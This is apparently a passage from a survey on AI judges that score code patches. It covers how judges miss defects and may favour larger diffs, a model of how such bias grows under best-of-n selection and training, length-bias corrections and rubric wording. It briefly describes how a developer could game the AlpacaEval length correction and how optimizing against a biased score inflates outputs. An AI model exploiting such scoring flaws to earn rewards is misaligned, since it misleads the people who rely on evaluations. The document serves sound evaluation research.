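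Current judges miss enough defects for this to matter. Of the 90 patches in Shen and colleagues' study, 55 were wrong even though they passed the benchmark's original tests. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run their own tests, but they still accepted many of these patches:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
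| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Some of these acceptances may be reasonable, because the issues behind 32 of the 55 patches may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. The rates also combine patches of all sizes, so they show that judges miss many defects but not whether they miss more in large diffs.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, did compare results by size. Five models reviewed 150 diffs, and the researchers scored how well each model's comments matched a list of known problems. The score, F1, combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest overall score:

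| Lines in the diff | Number of diffs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

The collapse above 50 lines may not show that size hides defects, because the large and small diffs came from different sources. The researchers made 100 of the diffs by planting a familiar bug in a short piece of code, and none of those was longer than 40 lines. The other 50 were real bug fixes from open-source projects. All 48 diffs in the two largest size groups must therefore be real, while at most two of the 102 smaller ones are. Comparing large diffs with small ones in this dataset is almost the same as comparing real changes with artificial ones.

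The lists of known problems differ too. For the real fixes, a program built the list by treating every removed or changed block as the location of a bug. Many real fixes also include reformatting or refactoring, so a reviewer that ignored a harmless change could lose points for missing a bug. Kumar and colleagues also don't say whether the models were shown each fix as merged, with the bug already gone, or in reverse.

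Another result in the same study suggests that these lists caused much of the collapse. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 real pull requests from a separate benchmark, where people had curated the list of problems. It scored 0.364, more than five times its 0.066 on the study's own real fixes. Those pull requests came from other projects, so the lists may not be the only reason for the difference. One of the researchers works for VibeOps, which makes an automated code review tool, and all five models used that tool's prompt.

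A fair test would be to plant the same bug in a small patch and a padded version of it, then compare how often the judge finds the bug in each. For patch A and the 11-line rewrite, the bug could be a loop that starts at the second element. Any difference in detection would then come from the padding.

Tests cover unneeded code less well, which gives some reason to expect a difference. When Goel and colleagues planted bugs in patched code, the agents' own tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in code the task needed but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. A judge that relies on such tests would have to find most of the remaining defects by reading the code.

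### No direct test of diff size

To find out whether judges favor large diffs, researchers would have to give a judge patches of different sizes that do the same thing and compare the scores. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments each lack something:

| Study | What varied | Same behavior in each version? | What the judge saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Length of the text | Not applicable | Prose answers |
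| Moon and colleagues | Unused code and length of names | Yes | Whole programs |
| Zhao and colleagues | A note about the candidates | Yes, the code was identical | Pairs of candidates |
| Kumar and colleagues | Size of the diff | No | Diffs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Size of the repair | Both versions passed the tests | Pairs of repairs, with people as judges |

The claim that some judges favor larger diffs is therefore an inference from some judges' preference for longer text. It is plausible because a larger diff usually contains more text, but the two preferences can also conflict. A judge that favors long code would choose patch A, the smaller edit, over the shorter `return sum(x)` version.

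The evidence about people is more direct. Zhu and colleagues had three developers compare 100 pairs of passing repairs, and the majority nearly always judged the smaller edit easier to review. The majority also judged it more faithful to the original code in 96.9% of decided cases, and all three developers agreed on that question for 89 of the 100 pairs. But neither question measures which patch the developers would rather merge, and some people might accept a harder review in exchange for an extra check.

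*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes that people prefer concise code. If they do, a judge that favors padded code misrepresents their preferences, but the assumption also needs to be tested on patches.

The easiest direct test would be to give those same 100 pairs to several model judges. Researchers could first ask the judges the two questions the developers answered, and then ask which patch is better. If a judge chose the smaller patch on the specific questions but the larger one on the general question, it could evidently identify which patch is easier to review, so its bias would lie in what it counts as good code.

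The test would also need pairs in which the smaller patch is incomplete, as in the monthly report example. Without such pairs, a judge that always picked the smaller patch would get a perfect score. Soumik needed truncated answers for the same reason.

As with training pairs, the same model should write both patches, because *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that judges systematically underrate the correctness of code written by people. The judges should also see each pair in both orders and without explanation from the model, so that neither position nor prose affects the result.

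## How a biased score selects larger patches, and how to correct it

Nobody has measured how strongly judges favor larger diffs, but a simple model shows what a bias of a given strength would do once developers use the score to select patches or train models. It also shows why the usual corrections for length bias can penalize a complete fix.

### Keeping the best of n patches

Suppose a model writes many patches for one request, and a judge gives each the score

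$$
S = Q + bZ + \varepsilon
$$

*Q* is the patch's quality, *Z* is the logarithm of its diff size, and ε is random noise with standard deviation τ. All three follow normal distributions. *Q* and *Z* each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for now they are independent. The bias *b* is the number of points that the judge adds for each standard deviation of size. (This is a different *b* from Soumik's.)

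The score's standard deviation is *s* = √(1 + *b*² + τ²), and its correlation with size is *b*/*s*. A patch that scores one standard deviation above average is therefore *b*/*s* standard deviations larger than average. The best of *n* patches scores *m*<sub>n</sub> standard deviations above average, where *m*<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, so

$$
\mathbb{E}[Z_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{b}{s}\, m_n
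$$

*Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) uses the same step in a proof. Choosing the highest-scoring of several Gaussian candidates shifts the chosen candidate's average by the expected maximum in the scored direction and does not shift it in the other directions.

Suppose *b* is 0.3, τ is 0.5 and *n* is 16. Then *s* is about 1.16, *m*<sub>16</sub> is about 1.77, and the winner is on average 0.46 standard deviations larger than the average candidate. If one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling of changed lines, the typical winner has about 37% more changed lines than the typical candidate. The increase would be 11% with two candidates and 52% with 64.

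Size accounts for only 7% of the winner's lead in score here, quality for 75%, and noise for the rest, because each part of the score contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described this split between true quality and noise for reward models.

The normal distributions are a simplification, but some evidence supports them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that a formula derived from choosing among normal draws explained 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments, which used chat prompts on many topics, including code. In the normal model, quality always rises with *n*, but in practice it can fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model to select answers to grade-school math problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%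 with 512 candidates, because a larger pool contains more unusual answers that the reward model overrates. Unusually large patches might cause similar errors, which the normal model leaves out.

### Training on the score

Developers who train on a score usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, which plays the same role as β in DPO, the best possible trained model has a known form, given in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

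$$
P^{*}(y \mid q) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, e^{S(y)/\beta}
$$

Before training, the density of *Z* is proportional to *e*<sup>−*z*²/2</sup>. Training multiplies it by *e*<sup>*bz*/β</sup>, and completing the square gives

$$
e^{-z^2/2}\, e^{bz/\beta} \propto e^{-(z - b/\beta)^2/2}
$$

The resulting distribution is normal, with the same spread and a mean of *b*/β. The noise doesn't affect it because the noise is independent of size. With a *b* of 0.3 and a β of 0.5, the average patch becomes 0.6 standard deviations larger, which means about 52% more changed lines.

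Selection raises average quality by *m*<sub>n</sub>/*s*, and training raises it by 1/β. In both cases, size grows by *b* standard deviations for each standard deviation of quality gained. Training can increase both further, since halving β doubles both shifts. The model puts no upper limit on quality, but in reality a patch that already meets every requirement can't get any better, although it can still get larger.

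Longer output after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the judge is biased. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that a common training algorithm, GRPO, lengthens responses by itself, especially incorrect ones.

### A bias too small to notice

If a judge compares two randomly chosen patches for the same request, it prefers the larger one with probability

$$
\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{b}{s}
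$$

The table applies this to three strengths of bias, again with a τ of 0.5 and one standard deviation equal to a doubling.

| Bias *b* | Verdicts for the larger patch | Extra lines, best of 16 | Extra lines, training with β = 0.5 | Extra lines, training with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 12% | 15% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 24% | 32% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 58.3% | 37% | 52% | 130% |

If *b* is 0.1, the larger patch would win about three more comparisons than the smaller one in a sample of 50, a difference well within chance. Distinguishing this judge from one with no preference would take roughly 1,200 random pairs. Yet training with the weaker penalty would make the trained model's patches about a third larger.

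Measuring the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem either. With a *b* of 0.3, the judge picks the better of two patches 83% of the time, compared with 85% for an unbiased judge with the same noise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) derives a general relationship between accuracy on single comparisons and loss after optimization, also for normally distributed noise.

Comparing pairs of patches that do the same thing is a far more sensitive test, because differences in quality no longer hide the bias. If one patch is four times as large as the other, a judge with a *b* of 0.1 prefers the larger one 61% of the time, and about 80 pairs are enough to detect this preference.

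### When larger patches really are better or worse

Size and quality are rarely independent. If many candidates leave part of the task undone, larger patches will tend to be better. If most candidates contain the fix and differ in how much they add, larger ones will tend to be worse. Let *r* be the correlation between size and quality. The winner's expected size becomes

$$
\mathbb{E}[Z_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{r + b}{s}\, m_n, \qquad s = \sqrt{1 + b^2 + 2rb + \tau^2}
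$$

and the shift from training becomes (*r* + *b*)/β. The table shows the change in the typical winner's size for the best of 16.

| Relation between size and quality | Unbiased judge | Judge with *b* = 0.3 | Same judge after removing all correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger is better (*r* = 0.3) | +39% | +81% | 0% |
| No relation (*r* = 0) | 0% | +37% | 0% |
| Larger is worse (*r* = −0.3) | −28% | 0% | 0% |

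In the last row, the biased judge seems neutral about size, but an unbiased judge would have chosen smaller patches. In the first row, about half of the growth is legitimate.

Many corrections can make selection worse, as the last column shows. A regression of score on size has a slope of *r* + *b*, so subtracting the fitted effect leaves *Q* − *rZ* + ε. If larger patches tend to be better, the corrected score penalizes size. In the first row, the winner's quality is 1.49 standard deviations above average with the correction and 1.56 without it, so the correction loses more quality than the bias did.

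In the request about the monthly report, the complete fix changes six lines and the partial fix changes two, so the complete fix is three times as large, or 1.58 doublings. With an *r* of 0.3, the correction lowers its score by 0.48 points relative to the partial fix. If the judge had rated the complete fix higher by less than that, the partial fix now scores higher.

### Subtracting a fitted length effect

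The best-known regression correction is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the model's win rate if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

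Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate against its own standard answers of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. After the correction, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. A developer could truncate a model's answers to the instructions it handles badly, so that its low scores coincide with short answers. The regression would then attribute those low scores to length and raise the model's corrected score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length coefficient. A coding model that returns partial fixes for hard requests would produce the same pattern without anyone intending it.

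The AlpacaEval correction adjusts a model's overall win rate, so it can't be used to choose between two patches. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects individual scores by estimating the average reward for answers of each length and subtracting it. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Combined with a simple length penalty, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, by 3.11 points on average. Using the corrected scores to label DPO pairs raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B.

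The method assumes that length does not predict quality on average (*r* = 0). Neither group tested its correction on patches, where that assumption often fails.

A safer regression estimates *b* alone, using a separate measure of quality. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings of short texts written by language learners. Length correlated at 0.56 with the model judge's scores and at 0.38 with people's. The regression therefore predicts the difference between the two scores. For each standard deviation of length, the judge adds 0.23 points more than people do. Subtracting only that amount would preserve the credit people give to longer texts.

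Sometimes this comparison shows no bias to correct. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human reference scores. Correcting for length would therefore have created a bias against longer answers.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for code completion, code edits and chat. For each criterion on a list, it subtracts the weight developers give the criterion from the weight a judge gives it. This identifies where judges and developers disagree but doesn't test a correction. The approach also treats developers' preferences as correct, so any bias they share with the judge remains.

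### Teaching a reward model to separate length from quality

Another option is to build the correction into a reward model. *ODIN* (2024) gives the model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, whose sum must predict people's preferences. Training strengthens the length output's correlation with the number of tokens and weakens the quality output's. Developers then use only the quality output.

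On a test set of chat answers, the correlation between reward and length fell almost to zero, and accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the average conceals a trade:

| Pairs in which people preferred | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN's error rate on the first kind of pair rose from 13.2% to 17.6%. In patch data, these pairs would include the complete fix for the monthly report. Developers might accept the tradeoff if most of their requests need small fixes, but they should measure the error rates in both rows.

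Better training pairs can reduce the conflict. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of chat responses that separate quality from verbosity. For patches, one kind of pair could contain the one-line fix for `total` and the 11-line rewrite that behaves the same. Another could contain the complete six-line fix for the monthly report and a partial fix padded to six lines. Because the patches in the second pair are the same length, the model can't rely on size and has to learn to recognize a complete fix.

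### Comparing only patches of similar size

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) avoids the regression by comparing each chatbot answer with a reference answer in the same length range. DPO still raised the tested models' scores under this method, but by less than under ordinary AlpacaEval, which suggests that length had inflated the original gains.

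They also found that detailed answers did better because they contained more information, not because they were longer. GPT-4's answers, when repeated three times, lost to the originals more often than they won. The additional corrections in a complete patch are also information, and matching patches by size removes any credit for them.

A judge could compare patches only with others in the same size range, such as one to three changed lines or four to eight. It would then rarely favor a patch for its size, but it would also never compare the two-line partial fix with the six-line complete one. Someone would still have to choose among the winners from each range, and always taking the smallest would select the partial fix. Tests that cover the whole request can rule out the partial fix before that choice is made.

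Smaller groups also make selection less effective. In the illustration, the best of 16 patches is 1.53 standard deviations above average in quality. If only four of the 16 fall in the chosen size range, the best of those is 0.92 standard deviations above average.

### Swapping the order and hiding the explanation

A judge can favor an answer because of the order in which the answers appear, so developers often have it compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. When Soumik did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's agreement with people on 400 pairs of chat answers rose by 4.7 points, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five judges in the study already had very little position bias, so the improvement may have come mostly from turning unstable verdicts into ties.

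Order can matter more for small models that judge code. In Zhao and colleagues' repair experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was about 18 points more accurate when the correct candidate came first, even without a note. They swapped the candidates' order to measure the bias rather than to correct it.

Swapping the order of the patches doesn't correct a size bias, because the larger patch is larger in both orders. Averaging the two scores can strengthen the bias's effect, because it reduces the noise that partly masks it. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the best-of-16 winner in the illustration would be 40% larger than the typical candidate instead of 37%. Breaking ties in favor of the smaller patch can also reject complete fixes. If the judge can't reliably determine whether the monthly report needs all three corrections, its two verdicts may disagree, and the rule will then choose the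 partial fix.

Hiding the author's explanation removes a different influence on the judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges evaluated answers to tasks that combine text with other media. Adding a plausible explanation lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of 12.7 points, and deliberately persuasive wording was no more effective. With the explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without it.

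There is evidence that descriptions attached to a code candidate change a judge's verdict. Zhao and colleagues found that a note about formatting and trivia had the largest effect on the GPT judge, lowering its accuracy on unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. They did not test hiding real explanations of patches.

An explanation can also contain information the judge needs. The root-cause fix for `invoice` removes a workaround from `receipt`, a function the user never mentioned. A judge that sees only the diff may mistake this for an unrequested change. It is better to give the judge the functions that call `total` and the test results, so it can check whether the edit is necessary without relying on the author's explanation.

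### Testing a correction after selection

A correction that works on a fixed set of answers can fail once developers optimize against the corrected score. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested Huang and colleagues' method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, with all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias for or against length. Using the corrected scores to select answers to math problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one model.

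Patches could easily produce the same mismatch, because some requests need far more code than others. A regression across all requests mixes the code a task needs with the padding in the patch. Developers should instead measure each patch's size relative to other candidates for the same request.

Corrections may not carry over to new data either. *One Bias After Another* tested one that removes a length signal inside the reward model. On data not used to fit the correction, the correlation between score and length did not fall significantly in the models with published intervals, and in one it rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

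Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. In a further experiment, *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model with a penalty on every token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model expressed more confidence in its answers. The same training without the penalty did not reduce accuracy. A direct penalty on edit distance would target patches more precisely than a token penalty, but it could also encourage incomplete fixes.

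Developers can check the correction by selecting patches with both the original and corrected scores, then running tests on the selected patches. They should report results separately for requests that need one edit and requests that need several. If the corrected score selects smaller patches for single-edit requests but more failing patches for multi-edit requests, it is penalizing necessary code.

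## Writing rubric items about unrequested changes

Corrections based on size treat necessary code and padding the same way, because both make a patch larger. With a scope item, the judge directly assesses whether the patch contains changes that the request doesn't need. How well this works depends on the item's wording and its weight in the rubric.

### How Agentic Rubrics builds a rubric

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Scale AI that writes a new rubric for every issue. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 spends up to 30 turns exploring the repository, then writes the rubric as a list of yes-or-no items. The agent can search files, read code and run commands, but it can't see the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's version history.

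Each item has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential) and belongs to one of four axes:

| Axis | Number of items | What the items check |
|---|---|---|
| File Change | 4 to 8 | The edits are minimal, local and sufficient for the fix |
| Spec Alignment | 3 to 6 | The patch meets the requirements in the issue |
| Integrity | 3 to 6 | The patch avoids weakened tests, broad refactors, mass renames and needless dependencies |
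| Runtime | 3 to 6 | The code should behave as intended when it runs |

File Change and Integrity contain the scope items and together make up about half of a typical rubric. However, some File Change items check whether the patch edits the right place, not whether it leaves other places alone.

GPT-5 then grades each candidate patch. It marks every item *i* as met (*s*<sub>i</sub> = 1) or not met (*s*<sub>i</sub> = 0), and the score is the share of the total weight that the patch earns:

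$$
S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}
$$

The judge receives the issue, the patch and the rubric, but not the repository or the coding agent's explanation, so each item has to include any other information the judge needs. The rubric writer's instructions are to avoid generic items, give exact file and function names, put only one requirement in each item, and not count anything twice.

For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, for example, a File Change item reads "Avoids adding unnecessary imports or dependencies to inset_locator.py", and an Integrity item reads "Maintains the public API signature of inset_axes without adding or removing parameters".

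### How well the rubrics select patches

The researchers tested the system on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two models each wrote 16 patches per issue, and each selection method chose one. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

| Selection method | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
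| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Agentic Rubrics closed more than half of the gap between random and perfect choice. It beat a judge without a rubric by 3.5 points on one set of patches and 4.0 on the other, or about 18 and 20 issues. With 500 issues, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance may account for part of either lead, but the rubrics came first on both sets. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per issue, against $0.52 for the tests and $0.74 for the comparison patch, the other two methods that explored the repository.

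Much of the benefit seems to come from reading the repository. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder's. For Qwen3-32B's patches, the result was slightly worse than using no rubric.

The rubric writer's ability also matters. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics written by Qwen3-Coder itself reached about 45% and those by Qwen3-32B about 43%, while the judge without a rubric reached 50.2%. Unreadable rubric files may explain part of this shortfall, since only 74.6% of Qwen3-32B's attempts produced a valid rubric and an invalid one gave every patch a score of zero.

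The scores also agreed fairly well with the tests. A randomly chosen passing patch by Qwen3-32B scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one 88.6% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.886). Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while failing ones spread widely, often around 0.4 to 0.5. The ROC-AUC pools all the issues, so it may partly reflect which issues were easy, and choosing among 16 patches for the same issue is harder.

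These results count only whether a patch passes, so they don't show that the scope items led to narrower patches. Follow-up experiments varied the rubric writer, its access to the repository and the judge, but did not remove the scope items. A useful next test would be to drop the File Change and Integrity items, select patches again, and compare the two sets of patches on pass rate and amount of unneeded code.

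### What the scope items caught, and what they got wrong

Patches that passed the tests earned nearly all the points on the Spec Alignment and Integrity axes, but many still lost File Change points for editing too much. This gives some idea of what the scope items add.

But the developers' own patches lost File Change points too. Under Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, developers' patches scored 0.82 on average, even though all of them pass the tests. Raghavendra and colleagues found that File Change items sometimes specified where or how much to edit more exactly than the developers' fixes justified. A patch can therefore lose a point on this axis either for doing too much or for making the right change in a different place than the item specifies.

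In the Matplotlib rubric, for example, the library's own code would fail two File Change items if they were read literally. The bug is a crash when someone saves a figure with an inset, a small plot inside a larger one. The code needs a renderer, the object that draws the figure, and looks for it through the attribute `self.figure`, which is empty. Both items require the patch to set `self.figure` in a particular method. In Matplotlib 3.10.7, the method in *inset_locator.py* instead gets the renderer from the figure and passes it along, without setting `self.figure`.

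A rubric for a Django bug is even narrower. One item reads "Limits changes to the ordered property method between lines 1218–1230". A correct fix that had to change a line outside that range would fail this item.

*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such items are wrong. For 100 issues, the researchers looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, and classified each item those patches failed. They rated 54% of these failures as useful and 46% as not useful. The most common useful failures were missed root causes (17.5% of all failures) and missed edge cases (15.1%). Unrelated changes were one of seven other useful categories that together made up about 21%. Some of the failures that were not useful came from items that demanded one particular fix or repeated each other.

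These percentages count failed items, not rejected patches. GPT-5 did all the rating, with no human raters, and it had also graded the patches, so it was partly checking its own verdicts. The 54% is better read as a rough sign that many strict items have merit than as a measured accuracy.

### Weights that favor the rewrite

A scope item can work exactly as intended and still fail to change the ranking. Take the request about the monthly report, which requires correcting the loops in `total`, `average` and `highest`. The narrow patch does only that. The rewrite also restructures all three functions and adds input checks. Suppose the rubric has these six items:

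| Item | Weight | Narrow patch | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` includes the last element | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `average` includes the last element | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `highest` includes the last element | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The functions raise a clear error for `None` | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The functions reject values that aren't numbers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Every changed line serves the request | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | **11** | **13** |

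The rewrite wins 13/15 to 11/15, although the judge marked every item correctly. The two items about invalid input give points for something the developer never requested, and together they outweigh the scope item.

The rubric also contradicts itself. A patch that adds the two checks fails the scope item, so no patch can earn all 15 points. Once a patch fails that item, further unrequested changes don't lower its score. A patch that fixes the loops and adds only the two checks gets 13 points, the same as the full rewrite.

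The best repair is to delete the two unrequested items. The narrow patch then scores 11/11 and the rewrite 9/11.

Another fix is to give the scope item more weight. If its weight is *w*, the narrow patch earns 9 + *w* points and the rewrite still earns 13, so the patch wins only if *w* is more than 4. On a scale that stops at 3, no allowed weight is enough. A weight of 5 would put the narrow patch ahead by 14/18 to 13/18, but the patch would still lose four points for leaving out checks that nobody wanted.

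A heavy scope item can also let a partial patch outscore a complete rewrite. Suppose a patch corrects `total` and `average`, leaves `highest` broken and changes nothing else. Under the repaired rubric, it scores 8/11 and the complete rewrite scores 9/11. They would tie if the scope item had a weight of 3, and the patch would win at any higher weight. If a complete fix matters more than a narrow one, the scope items together should weigh less than the lightest requirement.

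This is arithmetic rather than an experiment, but real rubrics do include items about unrequested changes. In another Matplotlib issue, saving a figure in Python's pickle format fails after a call that aligns its labels. The issue's rubric includes an item that begins "Handles edge cases where axes are deleted or garbage collected", but the issue as summarized doesn't mention those cases.

Common advice on rubric writing may encourage items that ask for unrequested changes. Guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) suggest that a model should fail about half of the items. This helps tell strong answers from weak ones. But when a request is simple and most patches meet it, a rubric writer can reach that failure rate only by asking for more than the developer did.

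### Four wordings of a scope item

Judges often overlook faults that no rubric item mentions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested this with written reports. When Claude Sonnet gave a free-form verdict, it passed every report that left out a finding. Six handwritten checks caught every flaw. Judges may overlook unrequested changes in the same way, so a rubric probably needs at least one item about them.

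The next table compares four possible wordings on three patches: patch A (the one-line fix for `total`), patch B (the rewrite with a new `ValueError`), and the root-cause fix for `invoice`, which corrects `total` and removes the workaround from `receipt`. Suppose `invoice` and `receipt` are in `billing.py`, `total` is in `helpers.py`, and the list of permitted files for the `invoice` request includes only `billing.py`. The verdicts follow from a literal reading of each item. No one has tested these wordings with a judge.

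| Item | Patch A | Patch B | Root-cause fix for `invoice` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patch is minimal" | Pass | Fail | Unclear |
| "Every changed line serves the request" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "No public function is renamed" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Only the permitted files are changed" | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Correct verdict** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

The rubric item "The patch is minimal" is too vague because it has no baseline for comparison. The root-cause fix for `invoice` is larger than the symptom fix, so a strict judge could fail the better patch. A judge could reasonably either pass or fail a correct fix that also removes one stray blank line.

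A rubric can make "minimal" less vague by describing several levels. The rubric in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) scores an item called "Minimal change principle" from 0 to 4. A patch gets 4 if its changes are minimal and sufficient, 3 if it includes a little harmless cleanup, and 0 if it is a refactoring too large to review. With an item weight of 2, each step down would lower the score by half a point, so a sweeping rewrite would lose more than a small extra check. The judge still has to decide where harmless cleanup ends, and the item doesn't define which changes are necessary.

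"Every changed line serves the request" is closest to what the developer wants, and it gives the correct verdict in all three cases. But "serves" is open to interpretation, and a judge that favors input checks could count a check for `None` as serving the goal of a working `total`. The item also applies to whole lines, and in patch B one line both corrects the range and renames the loop variable. A tighter version would be "Each edit makes the requested change, tests it, or keeps other code working after it." The rename and the `None` check would fail this version, and the edit to `receipt` would pass because it keeps that function working.

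A judge given only the patch may have no evidence that `receipt` calls `total`, but a rubric writer who has read the repository can state this in the item.

The rubric item "No public function is renamed" is easy to check, even with a program, but it catches only one kind of unrequested change, so it is best used alongside a broader item, not in place of one. It has to be left out when the developer asks for a rename.

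A list of permitted files is just as easy to check, but it misses rewrites inside a permitted file and may leave out a file that the fix needs. The boundary contracts that Eun and colleagues tested have the same weaknesses. A file list is safest when the developer has set the limit, for example by asking for a change to configuration files only.

### Specific without prescribing the solution

In Agentic Rubrics, rubric items written after exploring the repository led to better patch selection than items written without access to it. This evidence favors specific items but doesn't isolate the effect of wording. An item written without access might be "Modifies the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic", while the version written after exploration names the class `KeyboardTransform` and the file `transforms.py`. A judge can check the second version much more easily,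 but its writer also knew more about the code, and either difference could explain the better selection.

The consistency of repeated verdicts supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 graded 100 rubric items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, each five times. Its verdict changed at least once for 2% of Claude's items and 9% of Qwen's. Raghavendra and colleagues credit their instructions to write separate, self-contained items. But both models received the same instructions, so the difference between them must have another cause.

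A rubric item that names exact code can end up accepting only one solution. "Changes `range(len(x) - 1)` to `range(len(x))`" is clear, but it fails a patch that keeps the old range and adds `x[-1]` separately, or one that uses `sum(x)`. The `sum(x)` version may deserve to lose a point for replacing the whole body, but it fixes the bug, so an item about the fix shouldn't mark it as broken. It is better for that item to specify the result ("`total([1, 2, 3])` returns 6") and leave the amount of change to the scope item.

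A rubric writer should keep correctness and scope in separate items. If a single item says "Fixes the loop and changes nothing else", a judge would give the same mark to a patch that leaves the bug in place and a working patch that renames a variable.

People can catch many overly prescriptive items before anyone uses the rubric. For *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of coding tasks, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had experts write a reference solution that met every item. Three other experts then audited each task, and the researchers removed any item that at least two of the three considered invalid, overly prescriptive or ambiguous.

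An easier check is to grade several correct patches that solve the problem in different ways. If one of them fails an item because of its method, the writer should reword or delete that item. Grading only the reference patch is less useful, because that patch will pass even if an item requires its exact solution.

### Positive and negative wording

Many scope items are naturally negative, such as "no renames," "no new dependencies," and "no unrelated files." In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether negative wording affects a judge, using emotional support conversations rather than code. They wrote each of 12 criteria in four forms: a positive rule, a negative rule with the same meaning, a rule with a condition, and a rule with an exception. Six inexpensive models then applied all the versions.

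With English rubrics, a model gave different verdicts on the positive and negative versions in 12.1% of cases. The versions mean the same thing, so at least one verdict must be wrong. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, never did this with English rubrics on the short dialogues the researchers constructed for the test. It ran with more reasoning than the other models, so its size may not be the reason.

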